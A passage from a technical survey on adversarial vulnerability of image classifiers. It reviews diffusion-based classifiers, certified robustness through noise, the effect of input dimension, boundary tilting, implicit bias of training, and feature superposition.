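Most of the ℓ∞ robustness comes from the preprocessing. With it, an ordinary network reaches 71.68%, and replacing that network with the diffusion classifier adds only four points. The preprocessing uses a density model too, but not to compare class densities.

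Chen and colleagues adapted their attacks to the defence. For the full system, which has five preprocessing steps, they approximated the gradient because computing it exactly needed too much memory. They could compute the exact gradient for a version with one step, which kept 69.53% robust accuracy when the attack used the exact gradient and 69.92% when it used the approximation. This suggests the approximation is good, but it doesn't rule out a larger gap with five steps.

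They also derived the best possible diffusion model for a given set of images, and found that the resulting classifier had 100% robust accuracy. They take this as evidence that accurate densities lead to robustness. But the set included the test images, and the classifier in effect compares an input with stored images from each class. As with the distance measurements on CIFAR-10, robustness on a stored sample doesn't show how robust a classifier using the true density of photographs would be.

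### Guarantees from noise

Because someone may still find a better attack on these classifiers, *Diffusion Models are Certifiably Robust Classifiers* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2024) proves limits on what any attack could do. The proof relies on the bound being an average over Gaussian noise. When the noise is large compared with the distance $r$ that an attacker moves an image, the noisy copies of the old and new images overlap heavily. The average therefore can't change much, whatever the network computes.

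For the original diffusion classifier, this guarantees an average radius of only 0.156. To get stronger guarantees, they changed the classifier to work on noisy images and took a vote over 10,000 noisy copies of each input. If the winning class gets at least a share $p_A$ of the votes and every other class gets at most $p_B$, no perturbation shorter than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

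can change the result, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. With σ = 0.5, for example, a class with 84% of the votes is safe up to a radius of about 0.5.

This classifier had 91.2% ordinary accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Its certified accuracy was 82.2% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.25, 70.7% at 0.5 and 54.5% at 0.75. The best earlier method had a certified accuracy of 76.6% at 0.25. It also used a diffusion model, but only to remove noise before an ordinary classifier.

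The formula for $R$ contains no density, so it holds for any classifier that takes a vote over noisy copies of an image, including one whose densities are completely wrong. A good diffusion model helps because it can still classify the images correctly under the noise, so more of the votes agree.

### Density, averaging or randomness

The score-based classifier and the diffusion classifier both use networks trained to remove noise, but their robust accuracies at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 were 0% and 77%, respectively. The diffusion classifier was more robust even though its likelihood is less exact. The score-based classifier follows a single path from the attacked image, while the diffusion classifier averages over noisy copies of it. This difference may well explain the gap, but the classifiers also differ in their networks and training. A fairer comparison would compute both kinds of score with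 the same network.

An example with known densities shows that noise alone can make a classifier more robust. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes with a wide and a narrow coordinate (standard deviations 1 and 0.01), the Bayes-optimal boundary was only 0.068 from each mean. If the classifier instead uses the exact densities of the same inputs with added noise of standard deviation 0.1, the narrow coordinate becomes much less informative, and the boundary moves to 1.59 from each mean. The error on clean inputs rises from about 3 in a billion to 0.1%. Both classifiers use exact densities, so the gain in robustness comes entirely from the noise.

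Other results support the same conclusion. Zimmermann and colleagues tested their classifier on images with blur, noise and other common defects. It was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network overall (76.2% against 74.4%), but less accurate when they left out the noisy images (75.7% against 80.2%). Chen, Inouye and Gao raised the accuracy of their basic classifier from 83.30% to 88.26% by averaging likelihoods over noisy versions of each image. They also found that a diffusion classifier recognised sketches better than ResNet-50, while their own model and the flow of Mackowiak and colleagues did worse. They attribute the diffusion classifier's advantage to its denoising training, not to generative modelling in general.

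In *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers*, Yagoda, Abu-Hussein and Giryes (2025) added noise to images and trained a small classifier on the internal descriptions that a diffusion model computed from them, without using densities. For one classifier, accuracy under attack rose from 2% at a low noise level to 25% at a medium one and 39% at a high one, while accuracy on unattacked images fell from 88% to 73%. The exact figures deserve caution because some classifiers in the study did better against a set of attacks than against one attack in that set.

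Averaging over noise gives real protection, but random noise can make a defence look stronger than it is. If a system draws new noise each time, the attacker prepares a perturbation for one set of draws and the system classifies the perturbed image with another. Liu Yuezhang and Xue-Xin Wei, in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured this effect for diffusion purification, which adds noise to an image and removes it before an ordinary network classifies the result. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, robust accuracy was 71.9% when the noise varied and 23.7% when the attack and the test used the same noise. On ImageNet at 4/255, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5%.

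The standard remedy is to average the attack over many random draws, but this reduced the CIFAR-10 figure only to 59.3%. Most of the measured robustness depends on keeping the noise unpredictable. The higher figures are still meaningful, since a real attacker might not know the noise in advance.

Yuezhang and Wei tested purification, not generative classifiers, so their figures don't carry over directly. Chen and colleagues found that their own system's gradients varied much less between runs than gradients in purification, so they argue that randomness isn't the main source of its robustness. But they also report that robustness improved greatly when each preprocessing step used a single random noise level instead of averaging over all of them, and they attribute this to the added randomness. Repeating their test with fixed noise would show how much of the 75.67% remains.

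The robustness that remained in purification with fixed noise depended on how much purification shrank the differences between neighbouring images. When it reduced small perturbations to 55% of their length, robust accuracy was 0.1%. At 30% it was 8.6%, and at 20% it was 35.3%. Restoring the original image did not explain this robustness, because purified images were, on average, more than three times as far from the clean originals as the attacked images had been.

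Density affects this shrinking because a diffusion model removes noise by following the slope of the log density, which is steep in directions where images hardly vary. Perturbations in those directions shrink the most, while changes along the image manifold largely survive. The model therefore has to represent fairly accurately where images lie, but the defence doesn't have to compute the density of an image or compare the densities of two classes.

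## What the network and its training add

The score-based classifier and the diffusion classifier both learned from CIFAR-10 photographs, but the diffusion classifier was far more robust. That difference must come from the classifiers. Examining an untrained network is the clearest way to see what a network contributes by itself.

### Networks with random weights

*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) studies ReLU networks with random Gaussian weights. ReLU units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Each network has $d$ inputs, a fixed number of layers and a single output, whose sign gives the classification. For any given input, a short step along the gradient almost always flips that sign. The ratio of the step's length to the input's length is at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{d}$.

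A small step can change the decision of a linear classifier with random weights $w$. A random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given input $x$, so the score $w \cdot x$ is typically only about $\|w\|\,\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$. An attacker who moves straight along $w$ changes the score by $\|w\|$ per unit of distance, so a step of about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is enough to flip its sign. That is 1.8% of the input's length at CIFAR-10 size and 0.26% for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. The same argument applies to a random ReLU network, because Bartlett and colleagues proved that its gradient hardly changes over such a distance. The linearity explanation is therefore almost exactly right for random networks, though it describes trained networks only loosely.

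The theorem requires sufficiently wide layers, and its constants grow quickly with depth. Bartlett and colleagues also proved that if the depth grows like a power of $d$, a random network computes an almost constant function, whose output no attacker can flip. They leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear. Since a random network's outputs are meaningless, the theorem matters for image classifiers only if the fragility survives training.

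### Gradients that grow with image size

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, followed the same fragility through training. For a small ℓ∞ budget ε, an attack raises the loss $L$ by about

$$\varepsilon \sum_{i=1}^d \left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|.$$

A unit that adds up $d$ weighted pixel values usually starts training with random weights of variance about $1/d$, which keeps its output on the same scale as its inputs. The average weight then has a magnitude of about $0.8/\sqrt{d}$, so an attack that shifts every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the output changes it by $\varepsilon \cdot d \cdot 0.8/\sqrt{d} = 0.8\,\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. At a budget of 8/255, this change is 1.4 for a CIFAR-10 image and 9.7 for a 224 × 224 photograph, although the output is typically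 no larger than 1 in either case. Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted growth in proportion to $d$ because they kept the size of the weights fixed. Smaller starting weights would avoid the problem, but in a deep network the signal would fade out before it reached the output.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the $\sqrt{d}$ growth holds at the start of training for almost any feedforward ReLU network, including convolutional ones, however its layers are arranged. The proof doesn't cover residual networks, which have shortcuts between layers.

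To see what training does to this growth, they enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained a convolutional network at each size. The networks all had the same number of parameters and about the same accuracy. Their gradients still grew in proportion to $\sqrt{d}$, and the networks trained on larger images were more vulnerable. Shafahi and colleagues proved that copying pixels leaves the best achievable robustness per pixel unchanged, so the data can't be the cause. Adversarial training weakened the growth, at first with almost no loss of accuracy, and eventually removed it.

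The attacks in this experiment changed pixels by at most 0.08% of their range, a fifth of a brightness step. The theory's approximation is most accurate for such tiny changes, so the $\sqrt{d}$ rule may be less accurate for larger attacks, such as those at 8/255.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that gradients were much larger on test images than on training images, and that this gap grew with $\sqrt{d}$. They suggest that away from the training images, a network's gradients return to something like what they were before training. This would help explain why vulnerability rose with resolution in the 2026 study by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. But higher resolution isn't inherently a handicap. On about 80,000 ImageNet photographs in 12 broad classes, adversarially trained networks balanced accuracy and robustness better at 256 × 256 pixels than on shrunken copies.

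A linear classifier need not become more vulnerable as the number of pixels grows. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, trained linear SVMs to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 and at 200 × 200 pixels. Both had an error of 2.7%. The Euclidean length of the perturbation needed to fool them on 99% of digits rose from 4.6 to 31, which is almost the same change per pixel. Unlike random weights, their trained weights were aligned with the digits, so their scores on unaltered images grew as fast as the attack's effect on those scores.

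### Boundaries that tilt

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation of adversarial examples starts from the nearest-centroid classifier, which picks the class with the closer mean image. Its boundary is flat, perpendicular to the line between the two means, and passes through the midpoint. Tilting the boundary about that midpoint by an angle $\delta$ multiplies its distance from each mean by $\cos\delta$, which falls to zero at a right angle.

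Such a tilt can be almost free in ordinary accuracy. Suppose the data are Gaussian, with variance $v$ in one direction and a much smaller variance $v_z$ in another. Tilting the boundary from $\theta_1$ to $\theta_2$ along the narrow direction changes the classifier's answer on a fraction

$$\frac{1}{\pi}\left[\arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\tan\theta_2\right) - \arctan\!\left(\sqrt{\tfrac{v_z}{v}}\tan\theta_1\right)\right]$$

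of inputs. With $v = 1$ and $v_z = 10^{-6}$, going from 9° to 81° changes only 0.2% of the answers, while the distance from the means to the boundary can fall more than sixfold.

Tanay and Griffin attribute to overfitting the fact that training tilts a boundary even when it gains little by doing so. They made images whose left half was random noise and whose right half was black in one class and white in the other. A linear SVM learned to ignore the noise, and changing its classification required visibly turning black into white. They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. With regularization, which allows some training errors in exchange for a simpler boundary, the SVM's boundary stayed within 3° of the nearest-centroid classifier's. Without regularization, the SVM fitted every training image, its boundary tilted by 87°, and barely visible perturbations could change its classification.

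The same thing happened with real digits. As Tanay and Griffin weakened the regularization in seven steps, the tilt grew from 4° to 83°. Test error was lowest at an intermediate setting. At the weakest settings, the weights concentrated in directions where digits vary little, and the perturbations looked like noise, as they do for deep networks. Regularization also helped only when it measured distance in the attacker's terms. After Tanay and Griffin rescaled the digits to have equal variance in every direction, a regularized SVM had a test error of just 1.5%, but perturbations of around $10^{-18}$ could fool it. (Rounding errors in directions with no real variance made this case extreme.)

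Tilting is a hypothesis for deep networks. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) conjectures that adversarial training works by removing the tilt. If overfitting alone caused the tilt, more data should help a lot, but a million training images barely helped the convolutional networks that Richardson and Weiss trained on symmetric modelled faces. So if deep networks do have tilted boundaries, something besides overfitting must contribute to the tilt.

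### Training that prefers fragile networks

One candidate is the implicit bias of gradient descent. Many settings of a network's weights fit the same training data, and gradient descent ends up at some of them rather than others without anyone asking it to. For two-layer ReLU networks and the usual classification losses, earlier work had identified which ones. Once the network $N_\theta$ fits all its training data, gradient descent with very small steps moves its weights θ towards a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for solving

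$$\min_\theta \tfrac12\|\theta\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_i N_\theta(x_i) \geq 1 \ \text{ for every } i,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 or −1. Training thus favours small weights that still give every example a clear answer. For a linear classifier, the solution is also the boundary furthest from the training data. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, showed that with two layers, small weights and robustness can pull in opposite directions.

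Their example has $d$ training inputs. Each input has the value $\sqrt{d}$ in its own coordinate and 0 in all the others. Half the inputs have one label and half have the other. One network gives every input its own unit, with a negative bias that keeps the unit inactive unless the network's input is close to that one. A perturbation shorter than $\sqrt{d}/2$ affects only one unit and can't change the answer. A second network halves the first-layer weights and removes the biases. It gives the same outputs on all the training inputs with smaller parameters, so it does better on the criterion. But every training input is exactly at the threshold of all the other units, so an attacker can activate every unit of the opposite class at once. With $d$ = 3,072, the first network withstands any perturbation shorter than 27.7, while a perturbation of length 2.8 changes the second network's output from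 1 to −1.

Vardi and colleagues proved that this happens whenever the training inputs are nearly perpendicular, have length $\sqrt{d}$, and are few enough relative to $d$. With $m$ examples split fairly evenly between the labels, a perturbation of length about $\sqrt{d/m}$ fools the trained network on every training input, although some network of the same kind would withstand perturbations of length of order $\sqrt{d}$. The perturbation is a multiple of $\sum_i y_i x_i$, which resembles the faint blend of training images in Kumano and colleagues' theory. Apart from its sign, it is the same for every input and for every network that training could reach, so the theorem also explains why adversarial examples transfer between these networks.

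This theorem concerns errors on the training inputs, and real training sets are usually larger than it allows. In experiments with random points and random labels, Vardi and colleagues used up to $d^{1.5}$ examples, and a single small perturbation still changed the network's prediction on at least 92% of them. Using a network 80 times wider made almost no difference.

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (2023), Frei, Vardi and colleagues extended the proof to new inputs. Their data form $k$ Gaussian clusters, each with its own label, whose means have length $\sqrt{d}$ and are nearly perpendicular. Training on about $k\ln^2 d$ examples produces a network that classifies new inputs almost perfectly. Some two-layer network would also withstand perturbations of length up to $\sqrt{d}/8$, but the trained one fails against perturbations of length of order $\sqrt{d/k}$. If the clusters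 are tight, copying the label of the nearest training example is both accurate and robust. In the terms of the first section, $R^*$ and $R_n$ are then close to 0, so nearly all of the robust error comes from the network and its training.

This result still depends on the data, because the number of clusters determines how much robustness training can lose. With only a few clusters, $\sqrt{d/k}$ is of the same order as $\sqrt{d}$, and the theorem predicts no special fragility. With many clusters, a robust rule has to respond only to the cluster nearest the input. Training instead produces a network that responds to all $k$ cluster directions at once, as a linear classifier would, so an attacker can push along all of them together.

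Photographs don't meet the conditions of the proof. At CIFAR-10 size, the stated condition allows at most nine clusters, even with exactly perpendicular means and noise of standard deviation $1/\sqrt{d}$. Photographs are also far from perpendicular to one another, since a few broad patterns of light and dark account for most of their variation. The theorems cover only two-layer networks. They prove that ordinary training can cause vulnerability on harmless data, so training is a plausible reason for the convolutional networks' failure on symmetric faces, but nobody has derived that failure from the theorems.

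### What networks confidently accept

In a March 2026 study, Salvatore and colleagues asked which of all possible images a trained deep network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the class's perceptual manifold and define it as every image to which the network gives a probability above 0.9 for that class. To sample it, they started from uniform random noise and changed the pixels along the gradient until the probability passed that threshold.

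They then measured how many dimensions the samples occupy. The participation ratio uses the variances $\lambda_j$ of the samples along their principal directions:

$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2}.$$

It equals 1 if all variation is along one direction, and 3,072 if a set of CIFAR-10-sized images varies equally in all of them. The other measure compares each sample's distances to its two nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound when the dimension is high. These are typical values per class:

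| Images | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | about 10 | about 20 |
| Accepted by an ordinary network | about 3,060 | at least 500 |
| Accepted by the most robust networks | about 250 | about 150 |

The headline contrast of about 3,060 with 20 mixes the two measures, but the gap is enormous on either. For an ordinary ImageNet network, the participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, against about 20 for photographs. CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, gave similar results, even for a caption of random letters. (For CLIP, the threshold was a similarity of 0.6, while photographs typically reach about 0.3 with a simple caption such as "an image of a cat". Its "bedroom" set may therefore exclude most photographs of bedrooms.)

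Salvatore and colleagues argue that these sets cause adversarial examples because they fill so much of the image space that every image is close to all of them. As a model, they take a randomly placed ellipsoid with $k$ dimensions in a space of $D$. The average squared distance from a random point to it is about

$$\frac{D-k}{6} + \max\!\left\{0,\ \sqrt{\tfrac{k}{6}} - R\right\}^2,$$

where $R$ is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. At CIFAR-10 size, the squared distance falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for a full-dimensional one.

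The hypothesis predicts that more robust networks accept lower-dimensional sets. Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks with robust accuracies from 0% to over 70%, both measures of dimension fell as robust accuracy rose, though nobody had trained the networks to reduce them. The squared distance from noise to the accepted set rose from near 0 to about 600, and distances from photographs also rose. In the most robust networks, samples from some of the lowest-dimensional classes looked like a horse, a dog or a deer, but nearly all other samples looked like noise.

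The sampling method weakens this argument considerably, because for an ordinary network the participation ratio mostly reflects the images the search starts from. The search starts from noise that varies equally in all 3,072 directions and stops as soon as the network's confidence is high enough. An ordinary network reaches that confidence after a very small change, so the samples are still almost pure noise. A million images of pure uniform noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063, and Salvatore and colleagues measured about 3,060 with a million samples. If they had started from photographs, the samples would have stayed near photographs, and the ratio would presumably have been close to 10.

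This may also explain the correlation. A robust network requires larger changes before it becomes confident in a class. The search then moves further from the noise, towards patterns that the samples have in common, and the participation ratio falls. Robustness could therefore lower the ratio even if dimension did not cause errors. The correlation is also imperfect, since a network with 43.21% robust accuracy still had a ratio of 3,016 for frogs. A better test would be to train networks to be unsure about noise, without adversarial training, and check whether small perturbations of photographs still fool them.

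The word "dimension" is also misleading. A network's probabilities change continuously with the pixels, so the network also accepts a small ball of images around any image it confidently accepts. Strictly speaking, the set of images it accepts therefore has all 3,072 dimensions, whether or not the network is robust. The same is true of the set people accept if they can't see small perturbations, because they then accept a small ball of images around every photograph. They also accept drawings and noisy copies. The value of 10 describes only the photographs in CIFAR-10, which are a small part of what people would call a cat or a truck.

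The ellipsoid model also gets the scale wrong, since a squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, four times the greatest Euclidean length of an attack at 8/255. It remains true, and important, that a very small change to almost any noise image can make an ordinary network confidently assign it to any class. No person would do this, and adversarial training reduces the effect.

### Features that share directions

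Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, look for the cause in how a network stores information. On a common view, each feature a network detects corresponds to a direction in the values of one of its layers. A layer with 20 units can have only 20 perpendicular directions. If features are sparse, meaning that few are present in any one input, the network can store more than 20 by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlaps do little harm on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can activate many overlapping features at once. If 100 features each overlap a target feature by 0.2, activating each by 0.05 raises the target by 1. That perturbation has length 0.5, and a perturbation of the same length changing only the target feature would raise it by only 0.5.

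Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. Making the features sparser increased superposition and generally made the networks easier to attack. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, reports a more than threefold increase in vulnerability in such a model. Vulnerability dipped once, where the features were arranged in opposite pairs. Conversely, Gorton and Lewis found that adversarial training reduced superposition, with overlaps on average about twice as large in ordinary networks as in adversarially trained ones. But the adversarially trained networks were often more robust than their amount of superposition predicted, so the arrangement of the features must matter too.

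Nobody can set or directly measure superposition in a full-size network, so Gorton and Lewis used a proxy for it in ResNet18, an ImageNet classifier. They trained sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a layer's values from a few features at a time, and found that these worked better on more robust versions of the network. They take this as a sign of less superposition and say they know of no other explanation. Other work reports that adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features. If that happened here, the network would have fewer features to store, and the reduced superposition would be a side effect of robustness rather than its cause.

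*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) adds that correlations and sparsity in the data determine how features overlap, and that these overlaps help predict which attacks transfer and which classes are most vulnerable. Its experiments include vision transformers, but its insights come mainly from simplified models. It concludes that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability but does not show that it is necessary. According to the 2026 survey, the evidence from deep networks is more indirect because it consists of correlations between attacks and overlaps.

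### What a data-only explanation could absorb

Part of this evidence is also consistent with the view that the data alone are to blame. Low-variance directions, the number of clusters and the sparsity of features are all properties of the data. If the class means differ along a low-variance direction, even the optimal classifier relies on it, so some tilting is correct. The confident answers on noise also fit the weaker form of the low-density explanation, since a training set of photographs contains no examples of how to classify noise.

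Comparisons that keep the data fixed are much harder to explain by the data alone. An SVM trained on the same noisy black-and-white images was robust with regularization and fragile without it. On tight clusters, the nearest-neighbour rule is robust but a trained two-layer network isn't. In the superposition model, using 100 units instead of 20 would give every feature its own direction, whatever the sparsity. When copied pixels make a network more fragile, the added vulnerability can't come from the images.
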